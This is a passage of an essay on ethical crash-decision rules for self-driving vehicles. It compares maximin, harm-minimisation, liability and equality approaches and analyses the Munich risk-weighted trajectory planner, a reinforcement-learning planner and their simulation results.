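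However, leximin considers the number of people at risk only when the risks are exactly equal. Given a choice between exposing five people to a 0.90 risk of death and one person to a 0.91 risk, it exposes the five, which results in 4.5 expected deaths instead of 0.91. A designer could round the probabilities so that near-ties count as ties, but the choice in some cases would then depend on how coarsely they were rounded.

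### Does the number of people matter?

Keeling, who defended the use of trolley cases, rejects Leben's answer, partly because the algorithm compares probabilities of survival rather than survival itself. Survival is a primary good, Rawls's term for something people need whatever else they want. A probability of survival is only a chance of getting that good. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcome, and on every path of the two-way street the worst outcome is that somebody dies, so the rule could not rank the three paths if it were applied to survival itself. Leben obtains a ranking by averaging each person's good and bad outcomes into one probability, although he refuses to average across people.

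There is a good reason for that difference in treatment, because a person who takes a gamble can gain from it as well as lose, while the bystander gets nothing when the pedestrian's chances improve. But this argument is about fairness between separate people, whereas Leben's argument from the original position relies on self-interest. A self-interested person who could turn out to be anyone has no reason to fear a 1% chance of being the victim more than a 1% chance of dying in some other way.

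Keeling also draws on an axiom of standard decision theory, which holds that someone who prefers A to B and B to C would still prefer A to B if A came with a small enough chance of C. People act this way when they risk being hit by a car to cross a road for a better loaf of bread. Maximin violates the axiom if a chooser applies it to the places she might occupy, because it ranks options by the worst place, however unlikely she is to occupy it.

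Maximin can lead to many more expected deaths, as a larger version of the two-way street shows. Suppose a bus with 20 people aboard is following the oncoming car, and crossing would expose each of them to a 0.11 risk of death. The highest individual risk on that path is still 0.12, so under maximin the vehicle would still cross. The expected number of deaths is 0.29 + 20 × 0.11 = 2.49, compared with 0.24 on the pavement. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 24 people would face a risk of about 0.10 if the vehicle crossed and 0.01 if it mounted the pavement, so crossing would expose her to about ten times the risk in order to avoid a 1 in 24 chance of being the bystander.

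Leben can reply that a chooser behind a thick veil doesn't know there are 24 people. But the planner knows the number or has an estimate of it, and hiding it from an imaginary chooser does not make the people on the bus safer. The objection defeats maximin as a complete rule for emergencies, but it leaves open the view that the highest individual risk should carry some weight, especially when choosing between paths with similar totals, such as 0.29 and 0.24 in the original case.

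The business ethicist Tobey Scharding thinks it wrong to kill a smaller group just because it is smaller, since this disrespects the people in it. Scharding proposes an algorithm that recognises everyone's interests and will probably kill fewer people. A weighted lottery is one rule that does this. If a vehicle must kill either one person or five, it could spare the five with a probability of 5/6 and the one with a probability of 1/6. The single person benefits from having some chance of surviving, but the expected number of deaths rises from 1 to about 1.67, and the extra deaths are hard to justify to the five.

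### Leben's later defence

In his book, Leben argues that morality developed to make self-interested creatures cooperate, and that the best moral theory is the one that does this most reliably. He relies less on what people behind a veil would choose. He proves that if one option is better than another for someone and worse for nobody, leximin always ranks it higher. But such an option also has a higher total, so this doesn't distinguish leximin from utilitarianism.

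His argument against utilitarianism uses a different game. If two players cooperate, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If one exploits the other's cooperation, the exploiter gets 1,000 and the victim gets nothing. Exploitation produces the highest total but leaves the victim worse off than if neither had cooperated. Maximin selects mutual cooperation because the worst-off player then gets 2, more than under any other outcome.

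The argument is a fair criticism of simple addition in dealings that people could walk away from. But in the emergency, each of the three paths is better for some of the four people and worse for others, so a test of cooperation does not pick a path that all of them would prefer. Leben also applies the rule to dilemmas, but its success in cooperation does not show that it suits them.

Leben also predicts that a utilitarian algorithm would cause fewer collisions, while his own might cause fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this with millions of simulated interactions but reports no such test. If both algorithms used the same accurate probabilities of death, the utilitarian one could not produce more expected deaths in any given choice. Leben's could still produce fewer fatal crashes, since a crash that kills five people counts as one fatal crash.

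The helmet case is a problem for maximin too. With the numbers used earlier, the vehicle hits the helmeted rider, whose risk would be 0.20, to spare the other rider a risk of 0.35. Leben argues that such dilemmas are too rare to make riders stop wearing helmets. He also argues that the choice is not unfair, because the vehicle does not intend to punish anyone, and that if people in the original position would choose leximin, the result is fair by definition. His point about incentives is convincing for an individual rider, but his reply about fairness assumes what his critics dispute.

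### Worse off than when?

The book also changes the algorithm to compare gains and losses instead of final scores, which Leben thinks a fair rule should do. He imagines six people, one with a health score of 90 and five with a score of 5. One action would give all six a score of 30. Another would give the healthy person 99 and the others 10. Maximin selects the first action if only the final scores matter, but that action would lower the healthy person's score by 60 points, while the second would lower nobody's. Leben concludes that it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve the condition of others.

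A rule about losses needs a starting point for measuring them. For the two-way street, a designer could compare each person's outcome with their situation just before the pedestrian stepped out, when everyone was safe. Or she could compare it with what would happen if the vehicle simply braked, since the pedestrian is already in danger by the time the vehicle has to respond.

| Manoeuvre | Largest loss, compared with everyone being safe | Largest loss, compared with braking |
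|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.40 | 0 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under maximin, the vehicle enters the oncoming lane if harm is measured from the first starting point and brakes if it is measured from the second. A designer can therefore reach either verdict without giving up the theory. Leben's harm scores start from safety, since a path without a collision scores zero, so his vehicle would cross into the oncoming lane. The second starting point protects uninvolved people much as the duty of care does.

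Age has a similar effect. Leben considers weighting survival by the healthy years a person has left, though he expects this would cause public outrage. Suppose, as before, that the pedestrian has 10 years left, the passenger and the oncoming driver 40 each, and the bystander 60. If maximin compares expected years left, the elderly pedestrian is always the worst off, and the vehicle mounts the pavement because that leaves her the most, 9.8 years. If it compares expected years lost, the vehicle brakes, because mounting the pavement would cost the bystander 12 years.

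The result also depends on the period over which risk is counted. Rawls compared people's prospects over their whole lives, and a planner that treats each emergency separately does not account for how risks add up. Suppose half the population always walks, the other half always drives, and the emergency on the two-way street occurs many times. Each time, the people on foot bear a combined risk of 0.40 if vehicles brake, 0.05 if they cross into the oncoming lane and 0.22 if they mount the pavement. The people in vehicles bear 0.01, 0.24 and 0.02 respectively. The risk to the worse-off group is lowest if vehicles mount the pavement, though only slightly, at 0.22 compared with 0.24 for crossing. Maximin therefore selects the pavement here, whereas it selected the oncoming lane for a single emergency.

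### Who counts as involved?

None of these agreements gives the bystander special protection, because a chooser who might end up in anyone's position has no more reason to protect the bystander's than any other. Hübner and White consider this a fatal flaw. They compare Gogoll and Müller's argument with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Harris, in which every citizen has a lottery number. When two patients need new organs, a computer draws a number, and doctors kill the person who holds it and use the organs to save the patients. The lottery improves everyone's chance of survival, yet almost nobody would accept it.

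Hübner and White propose minimising harm among the people involved in an emergency while protecting those who are not. They offer two ways of distinguishing these groups. Under the first, people who would be unharmed if the vehicle did nothing have a right not to be harmed by it, and this right takes priority over the right of people already in danger to be helped. Foot might reply that the vehicle harms someone whichever way it goes. Hübner and White answer that the designer is more like an outsider deciding whether to divert a trolley than like the trolley's driver.

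Their second approach considers what each person can reasonably claim. They borrow a case from Thomson in which a runaway trolley is heading for five railway workers who knew about the danger and received extra pay for it. The mayor had invited a picnicker to the side track and assured them that it was safe. Thomson thought the mayor should not turn the trolley towards the picnicker, even to save five. In traffic, someone sitting in a café can reasonably expect to be safe and may get no benefit from the vehicle, whereas drivers have knowingly entered a dangerous situation.

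The two approaches lead to different paths on the two-way street. Under the first, the oncoming driver and the bystander are both uninvolved, which leaves only braking. Under the second, the oncoming driver counts as involved because he chose to drive. The bystander is still uninvolved, which rules out the pavement, and crossing has fewer expected deaths than braking (0.29 against 0.41), so the vehicle crosses. Hübner and White deliberately leave the choice between the two approaches open, but a designer has to make it, and the oncoming driver's life may depend on it.

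The second approach is harder to apply than it looks, because a resident who opposes cars may have to cross a busy road every morning, and it would be odd to say she freely accepted its dangers. The first approach is more practical in that other people can tell where a vehicle will not go. Its weakness is that it protects the uninvolved person equally whether the person in the vehicle's path was reckless or did nothing wrong.

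### Responsibility for the danger

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that people who create a danger should bear more of it. In his first case, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop, but she can either hit them or steer onto a footpath where a man is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer at the man, although doing so would put one life at risk instead of three.

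In Kauppinen's second case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off the closed course and jump over a barrier in front of a car, reasonably believing that the road is closed to traffic. The driver again has to choose between hitting three people and hitting one. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one this time, because the runners could not have known that they were creating a danger.

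Kauppinen derives three conditions from these cases. Someone is responsible for a dangerous situation if she could have known that her action might create one, if she had an alternative that wouldn't have burdened her unreasonably, and if she acted voluntarily. The lost runners don't meet the first condition. Someone who runs into the road to escape a terrorist attack doesn't meet the second. A person who meets all three becomes liable, which means she loses her right not to be harmed in that way. Kauppinen adds that liability comes in degrees and doesn't imply that she deserves to be hurt.

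Where liability doesn't settle the matter, Kauppinen would minimise harm, but only by comparing harms of similar seriousness. For example, a driver should let a rockslide wreck a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage a cyclist's arm. His main reason for considering liability is that it seems unfair for someone to bear the harm from another person's choice when they had no part in it. He also appeals to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a rule is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. The students could have avoided the danger by walking home, so they have a weaker objection than Sven to a rule that puts the risk on them.

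That argument supports giving the students' risk less weight, but it doesn't show how much less. One way to express it is to multiply the risk to a person at fault by a discount d between 0 and 1. On the two-way street, the totals become

braking: 0.01 + 0.40d

crossing: 0.24 + 0.05d

mounting the pavement: 0.22 + 0.02d

Braking has the lowest total when d is below 0.21 / 0.38, or about 55%. Above that, mounting the pavement has the lowest total, and crossing is never the best option. Compared with mounting the pavement, braking adds 0.38 to the pedestrian's risk and reduces the others' risk by 0.21, so at the threshold an innocent person's risk counts for about 1.8 times as much as hers.

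Stepping out against a signal probably does not justify such a discount. The students were racing drunk and paid no attention to traffic. A pedestrian who misjudges a gap by a second has made a mistake that most people make at some time, and may die as a result. Kauppinen holds that liability comes in degrees, which suggests a small discount for a small fault. With d at 0.8, for instance, the vehicle would still mount the pavement and endanger someone who had made no mistake. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is probably relying on the bystander's right not to have danger redirected towards her, rather than on the pedestrian's fault.

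### What a vehicle can know about fault

A camera may show that someone stepped off the kerb while the signal was red, but it usually can't show whether she was running from an attacker, had been pushed, or thought the signal had changed. A young child who chases a ball into the road may be moving voluntarily but doesn't understand the danger well enough to be responsible for it. The same is true of some adults with dementia, who look like any other pedestrian.

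If the vehicle is unsure, it can weight the discount by the probability r that the pedestrian is at fault. Her risk then counts for

1 − r(1 − d)

of an innocent person's. Suppose that society has settled on a discount of 50% for pedestrians at fault. Braking has the lowest total only when this weight falls below about 55%, so r must be at least 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.25, the vehicle would need to be about 60% sure. Even if the risk to a pedestrian at fault counted for nothing, it would need to be about 45% sure. A red signal alone might not justify 90% confidence on a street near a school.

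A mistake about fault also does more harm than an ordinary misreading. If the software takes a frightened child for a careless adult, it gives less weight to the life of someone most people think deserves extra protection. The software might also learn to associate fault with clothing, disability or the way people walk, and would then protect some groups less for reasons unrelated to what they had done.

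Kauppinen thinks that people are fairly good at telling a reckless cyclist from one who didn't notice them, but that present and near-future vehicles can't pick up such cues in time. He suggests, as one compromise, that human drivers take control where vehicles share the street with many pedestrians. He admits that this would probably lead to more accidents overall, though it might save some innocent lives. That seems a bad trade for most streets, since drivers in an emergency rarely have time to judge why somebody stepped into the road.

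Averaging is of little help here, because giving a fixed lower weight to everyone who crosses against a signal would treat people who are fleeing the same as people who are reckless. It may be better for the planner to ignore fault and leave it to the courts, which have time to hear evidence after a crash. Courts can make whoever caused the crash pay for it, but they can't transfer an injury or a death to that person, so this only partly answers Kauppinen's complaint.

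### Should the passenger bear more of the risk?

Passengers bear some responsibility for the risk because they are using the vehicle, and this is the only judgement of responsibility that doesn't require inferring what someone was thinking. Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, who keeps his self-driving car in perfect order. A freak fault sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, and the car can avoid her only by going into a ravine. Jerry isn't to blame for the fault, but he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew could endanger others. Janey took no comparable risk, so the programmer, who has no special duty to either of them, should by default give Jerry the larger share of the danger.

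Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that Jerry acted no differently from every other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability. A human driver in Jerry's place might be allowed to refuse to sacrifice herself, but Kauppinen thinks someone programming a car in advance doesn't have the same permission, because accepting a tiny chance of dying in a rare accident is a much smaller sacrifice than driving into a ravine.

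Since Jerry's liability is slight, Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. Software could do this reliably, unlike a human driver. A weighted lottery is the best available way to share a harm that can't be divided. But the proportions are no better justified than the discount, and the case for them depends on who is in the car. A child in the back seat did not choose to travel, and a patient on the way to hospital may have had no reasonable alternative.

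On the two-way street, this view's answer depends on the pedestrian. If she was reckless, she and the passenger are both liable, and braking puts the whole 0.41 on them. If she is a lost child, only the passenger is liable. Crossing then puts the least risk on everyone else (0.17, compared with 0.22 for the pavement and 0.40 for braking) and the most on the passenger.

### Self-driving vehicles among human drivers

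When self-driving and human-driven vehicles share the roads, how much risk passengers should bear becomes a question about how risk is divided between groups. Berkey points out in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that self-driving vehicles will be able to shift danger away from their occupants in ways that human drivers cannot. If wealthier people buy these vehicles first, programming them to protect their occupants would shift risk from richer people to poorer ones.

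In one of his cases, a bus on a cliff road has swerved into the path of a self-driving car. If the car continues, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing all 31 people aboard, which amounts to about 28 expected deaths. If the car hits the cliff wall instead, its single occupant has a 10% risk of death. Minimising harm and protecting the less wealthy both favour hitting the wall.

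Berkey's other main case involves a self-driving sports utility vehicle (SUV) approaching a car that has stopped across the road with two people inside. The SUV can hit the car, which would almost certainly kill the car's passenger, or hit a concrete wall, which carries a 2% risk of death for its own occupant. It can also cut across the path of an oncoming truck. This is safest for the SUV's occupant, who would have a 90% chance of escaping without injury, but there is a 70% chance that the truck would swerve and hit the stopped car. That collision would have a 90% chance of killing both people in the car, so the expected number of deaths is 1.26. The SUV itself might not hit anything, so counting only collisions involving the company's own vehicles would miss the harm.

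Berkey proposes that vehicles should spread risks as equally as possible among everyone who might be harmed, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is such a reason, and takes priority over equality. He doesn't expect many conflicts between the two, because hardly anyone can predict which side of a conflict she will be on. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who always drives along a particular road in the direction that harm-minimising vehicles tend to endanger.

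Between people in vehicles, his principle therefore adds little to harm minimisation except a strong objection to protective settings. It makes more difference for people on foot. Berkey suggests that vehicle users should bear a larger share of the risk than pedestrians and cyclists, because driving endangers others much more than walking does. It may even be wrong to steer at one pedestrian to save several passengers. On the two-way street, this favours the oncoming lane over the pavement. In the oncoming lane, the passenger and the other driver would each face a 0.12 risk, and the two people on foot would share a risk of 0.05.

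Buyers of self-driving vehicles could object that they have made the roads safer and earned some extra protection. Berkey would accept this if everyone could afford to switch, since people who kept driving themselves would then be choosing to impose more danger. He thinks the claim fails as long as price keeps many people from switching. For the same reason, he is uneasy about large conventional SUVs, which protect their mostly wealthier occupants by putting people in smaller cars at greater risk.

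A harder objection is that even self-driving vehicles that favor their own occupants might make everyone safer than today, so refusing to sell them would leave poorer drivers worse off too. Berkey agrees that unequal gains would be better than none, but he doubts that companies have to choose between the two, since buyers who understood how safe the vehicles were might accept a fair setting. The survey answers on self-protection give some reason to doubt that they would.

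Berkey says every company is obliged not to be the first to sell vehicles that systematically favour their occupants. But if one company does, he thinks the others are most likely permitted to follow. In Gogoll and Müller's dilemma, this is how buyers and sellers reach the outcome where every vehicle favours its occupants and each passenger's risk is 0.11. A company's duty not to go first could delay that outcome, but only a rule that binds every company could prevent it.

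## Can one planner combine several theories?

Berkey's proposal already combines two moral ideas by sharing risk equally unless that would raise total harm. A cost function can combine more by giving each idea a weight. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a planner of this kind, built by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich. Its cost function weighs total risk, equality, the worst possible harm and responsibility for the danger. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger developed the planner further and surveyed the public about the weights.

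### Estimating each person's risk

The planner starts from a route along the lane. Every tenth of a second, it generates candidate paths by varying the vehicle's speed and its sideways distance from the route two seconds later.

For each path, the planner needs the probability of hitting each road user. A neural network predicts where a road user will be at each later tenth of a second, using up to two seconds of their past positions, the movements of others nearby and a map of the lanes. Each prediction is a normal distribution, with a most likely position and a spread around it. The collision probability p is the share of that distribution that overlaps the space the vehicle would occupy.

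The harm model has two steps. It first calculates how much a crash between road users A and B would change A's velocity, and then converts this into a harm value between 0 and 1:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv_A − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The researchers fitted the constants c₀, c₁ and c_area to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without such protection. The constant c_area accounts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. H is the probability that A suffers at least a serious injury, meaning level three or higher on a standard medical scale.

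*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses this model and gives values of 4.457 for c₀, 0.177 for c₁ and 0.244 for c_area in a side impact. If a two-tonne car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a stationary one-tonne car in the side, the smaller car's velocity changes by 10 metres per second, and H is about 0.08. If both cars weighed one tonne, H would be about 0.05. The formula is unreliable for very gentle contact, since it gives a harm of 0.015 even when the velocity does not change.

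The Munich researchers deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but their planner gives the two equal weight. H measures only the chance of passing one threshold, so a crash that is certain to kill and a crash that is certain to disable both score close to 1.

The model does not use age or sex. The researchers also corrected a bias in the crash data, which made impacts on the driver's side look worse only because someone is always in that seat. They gave both sides of the car the same value.

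Finally, the planner multiplies p by H at each moment and takes the highest product as that person's risk on the path:

R = max over time of (p × H)

Taking the maximum avoids counting the same near miss 20 times in two seconds, but it understates the danger when a path brings the vehicle close to the same person twice. The probabilities also account only for uncertainty about where other people will go, not for errors in detecting them. Geisslinger adds that the predicted distribution extends beyond the edges of the road, so the planner tends to underestimate the probability of collisions on the road.

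### The limit on acceptable risk

Before comparing costs, the planner sorts the candidate paths into four validity levels. From lowest to highest, these contain paths the vehicle physically cannot follow, paths that lead to a predicted collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. The planner considers only the highest level that contains any paths. If there are valid paths, it minimises the combined cost of risk, lost progress and discomfort. Otherwise, it minimises the risk cost alone.

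Geisslinger illustrates the risk limit with a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the vehicle overtakes, because the drawback of staying behind the scooter outweighs the small risk of passing it. With a limit of one in ten million, the overtaking paths become invalid and the vehicle stays behind, even without a rule about scooters or passing distances.

However, a limit on the risk of each path does not limit the risk of a whole journey. Suppose the limit is a one in 100,000 chance of serious injury and a vehicle is always at that limit. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so the vehicle would cause a serious injury about every 56 hours. Real driving would stay far below the limit most of the time, but a regulator who approved it would still need to know how often vehicles came close to it.

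### Four moral terms in one formula

The risk cost of a path has four parts, where n is the number of road users:

J_B = (1/n) × Σ R_i

J_E = the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users

J_M = (largest H_i)^γ

J_R = Σ r_i R_i, with each r_i at least 0 and below 1

The Bayes term J_B is the utilitarian part. The equality term J_E penalises differences in risk. The maximin term J_M depends only on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Harm values are usually much larger than risks because collisions are improbable, so the exponent γ shrinks J_M to roughly the size of the other terms.

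The responsibility term J_R reduces the weight given to people who create the danger. The planner works out the area each road user could reach while obeying traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user is responsible, and their degree of responsibility, r_i, depends on how serious the violation is. Drivers also get a small r_i just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, and the driver behind is responsible for a rear-end crash. The researchers accept Kauppinen's point that the vehicle can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life.

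In Geisslinger's final version, the risk cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B/n) J_R

The division by n in the last term is important because without it, the planner could lower its cost by putting a responsible person in more danger. The formulas in the 2022 preprint of *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* omit the division and give the responsibility term the full weight w_B. With four road users and an r_i of 0.5, the Bayes term would then add a quarter of the responsible person's risk, and the responsibility term would subtract half of it. With the division, that person's risk counts for half as much as anyone else's in the Bayes term, but it still adds to the cost.

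Geisslinger argues for mixing principles because each one fails badly on its own. A planner using only equality would prefer a path certain to cause two people the greatest possible harm over one that gives a single person a 10% chance of a slight injury, because the first path treats both people the same. A planner using only maximin would choose two certain collisions with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over two 50% chances of a harm of 1.0, although the first choice has the higher total risk.

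### The mixture on the two-way street

The table shows the Bayes and equality terms for the emergency. Each of the four people is counted once, and both terms have a weight of 1.

| Manoeuvre | Bayes term | Equality term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.1025 | 0.2017 | 0.304 |
| Cross into the oncoming lane | 0.0725 | 0.0717 | 0.144 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.0600 | 0.1000 | 0.160 |

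The vehicle crosses into the oncoming lane. If the weight on equality is less than about 0.44 times the weight on the Bayes term, the vehicle mounts the pavement instead. The maximin term is the same for all three paths because someone could die on each and the term, unlike Leben's rule, doesn't depend on how likely that is. In a real vehicle, the maximin term would vary with the speed of each impact, which would favour hard braking.

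If the pedestrian is responsible for the danger, her share of the Bayes term shrinks. With the Bayes term alone, this works like the earlier discount for fault, and the vehicle would brake once r exceeded about 0.45. If the equality term is added at the same weight, the vehicle would never brake, however reckless she had been, because that term still includes her full risk.

Equal weights can also make the planner choose a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose two people face risks of 0.2 and 0 on one path, and 0.2 and 0.1 on another, with the same worst possible harm. The second path has a higher Bayes term, at 0.15 against 0.10, but a lower equality term, at 0.10 against 0.20. The sum is 0.25 for the second path and 0.30 for the first, so the planner chooses the second and endangers someone just to make the risks more even. This can happen whenever the weight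 on equality is more than half the weight on the Bayes term. A designer who wants to include equality therefore has good reason to keep its weight low, or to discard any path that is worse for someone and better for no one.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

The three researchers compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran each in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were dangerous situations designed by hand. With equal weights on the terms, the ethical planner exposed the vehicle to about as much risk as the selfish one and exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

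Geisslinger repeated the test with the weights from his survey (0.53 for the Bayes term, 0.35 for maximin and 0.12 for equality) and with each principle alone. The table gives the total estimated harm from all the simulated crashes, separating people in other vehicles from vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them).

| Planner | Own vehicle | People in other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
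|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner caused little more than half the harm of the standard one, because avoiding crashes to protect the vehicle also protects the people it would have hit. The moral terms mainly affected who bore the remaining harm. Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91 but increased harm to the vehicle by 0.51 and to people in other vehicles by 1.07. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the vehicle, but in his figures the increase was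 about twice as large for people in other vehicles.

These results give little reason to prefer the mixture to plain utilitarianism. The Bayes planner caused less harm overall, and the mixture did better only for vulnerable road users, by 0.08. Maximin performed almost as badly as a planner that ignored risk, probably because it disregards probability and so gives up safety elsewhere to avoid severe crashes that would hardly ever happen.

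None of these differences is very reliable. A total of 15 corresponds to roughly 15 serious injuries, so the gap of 0.33 between the mixed and selfish planners is less than one injury. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle, so they might drive slowly into the back of it where a real driver would have braked. The researchers switched off the responsibility term for the same reason, so the test provides no evidence about the most disputed part of the formula. TUM (2023) reported that the planner had been tested only in simulation and that road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow.

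The limit on acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between the mixed and selfish planners did. Adding a limit of one in 1,000 to the mixed planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 14.13. A limit of one in 10,000 cut it to 13.32, and one in 100,000 to 12.00. At one in a million, harm rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the simulation, in which slowing down or stopping can cause a crash because nobody behind reacts. The limit hardly changed how harm was divided between the groups.

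### Learning to keep risk below a limit

Li and Okhrin put similar terms into a driving system trained by reinforcement learning. Their network, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a sideways position and how long to take to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional software then turns this choice into a smooth path and steers the vehicle along it.

The network earns rewards for speed, progress and reaching its destination, and loses them for jerky driving and collisions. A separate cost combines the Bayes, equality and maximin terms with equal weights and has no responsibility term. During training, the network has to

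maximise expected reward, subject to expected total risk cost ≤ η

where η is a limit that the designers set. The algorithm enforces the limit with a multiplier that grows while the cost is too high. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training also replays them to the network more often than uneventful ones.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risks at their strictest limit, 0.6.

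| System | Risk to others | Risk to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on the vehicle's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

In one test scene, the vehicle follows a cyclist on a two-way road with queuing traffic in the opposite lane. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while the other versions Li and Okhrin compared tried to squeeze past. Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the vehicle. This holds at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest, the selfish version had the lower risk to the vehicle, 0.025 compared with 0.031.

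The results also suggest that limiting risk works better than subtracting it from the reward, but only when training includes extra replay of dangerous moments. Without that replay, the version with a limit on everyone's risk scored 0.165 for risk to others, slightly worse than subtraction. Risk also varied widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.074 around the average of 0.071. The tests assumed perfect perception and calculated risk from the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random noise added. A vehicle on the road would have to predict those paths.

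### Weighing claims

The French AVEthics project, which included Evans and her colleagues, combines moral ideas differently. Its ethical valence theory holds that everyone affected has a claim on how the vehicle behaves. A claim's strength depends on how badly the person could be hurt and on their valence, a rank that reflects how much protection society thinks that kind of road user should have. The vehicle has a moral profile that determines how it treats its passengers' claims. Under one profile, passengers accept some danger, up to a limit, when others have stronger claims. Under another, passengers come first until the danger to others becomes severe.

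Designers can use the valence to account for facts that the Munich formula omits. On the two-way street, they could give the bystander a higher valence than the oncoming driver because she is on foot and did not choose to be involved in the danger. They would still have to justify the ranking, and a valence that depended on age or social status would raise the same objections as the Moral Machine data.

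*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), by members of the same group, questions whether it makes sense to call such a vehicle an artificial moral agent. It presents their method as a way to represent people's moral positions and test whether society would accept the resulting behaviour, without claiming to establish what morality requires. They are right that the software understands nothing about claims. But the title is an overstatement, because whoever sets the valences decides whose safety comes first, and that is a moral decision even if the designer bases it on what the public will accept.

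### Who should set the weights?

Geisslinger used an online survey based on Rawls's veil of ignorance to estimate how people weigh the principles. Each of its nine questions offered two ways of distributing risk between two people. In one question, the first option gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. The second gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1. The total risk is 0.48 either way, so the options are equal under the Bayes principle. Equality favours the second option and maximin the first. A person's nine answers narrow down the weights that fit their judgements.

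After people who had clicked through too quickly were excluded, 247 participants remained. Some combination of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of them, compared with about 7% for random answers. This is fair evidence that the principles describe many people's judgments about these choices. The average weights are not necessarily representative, however, because 80% of the participants were men and most were from Germany.

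On the two-way street, the average weights give costs of 0.078 for braking, 0.047 for crossing and 0.044 for the pavement, leaving out the maximin term because it is the same for all three. The vehicle therefore mounts the pavement, which has the lowest cost. Many participants might reject that result, because the survey did not include the fact that one of the two people had been safe until the vehicle turned towards her.

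The survey weights also don't transfer neatly to the road. Participants compared collision probabilities of tens of percent, but most collision probabilities in traffic are tiny. On the road, the influence of the maximin term depends heavily on the exponent γ, which the participants did not choose. Geisslinger points out that an average is a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests that future surveys ask people whether they could accept a given setting, which is a better question for a rule that applies to everyone.

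Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim start from the designer's own doubt. In *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017), they consider someone who knows the facts but is unsure which moral theory is true. She could follow the theory she finds most plausible, but that ignores how much might be at stake according to the others. They favour maximising expected moral value, which weights each theory's verdict by the designer's confidence in the theory:

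expected moral value of a path = Σ over theories (confidence in the theory × value the theory gives the path)

Suppose a designer is torn between act utilitarianism and a duty not to shift danger onto uninvolved people. The first theory counts expected deaths, and the second counts only the risk shifted onto the oncoming driver or the bystander. If a unit of shifted risk is as bad as a unit of expected deaths, and her confidence in the duty is c, the expected badness of each path is:

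braking: 0.41(1 − c)

crossing: 0.29(1 − c) + 0.12c

mounting the pavement: 0.24(1 − c) + 0.20c

The vehicle mounts the pavement when c is below about 0.38 and brakes when c is above 0.5. Between those values, it crosses into the oncoming lane, which neither theory ranks first. This may be a sensible compromise, because crossing is not the worst option under either theory.

The method's weakness is that it assumes the two theories share a scale. If shifting risk is twice as bad as the designer assumed, the vehicle brakes once her confidence in the duty exceeds a third. If the duty is absolute, the vehicle brakes even if her confidence in it is only 1%. Neither theory provides a rate for converting between their scales, so the designer has to choose one, and her choice affects the path as much as her confidence does. The method can still show whether a decision depends on the moral dispute.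 If every theory she takes seriously favours the same path, she does not need to resolve the dispute.

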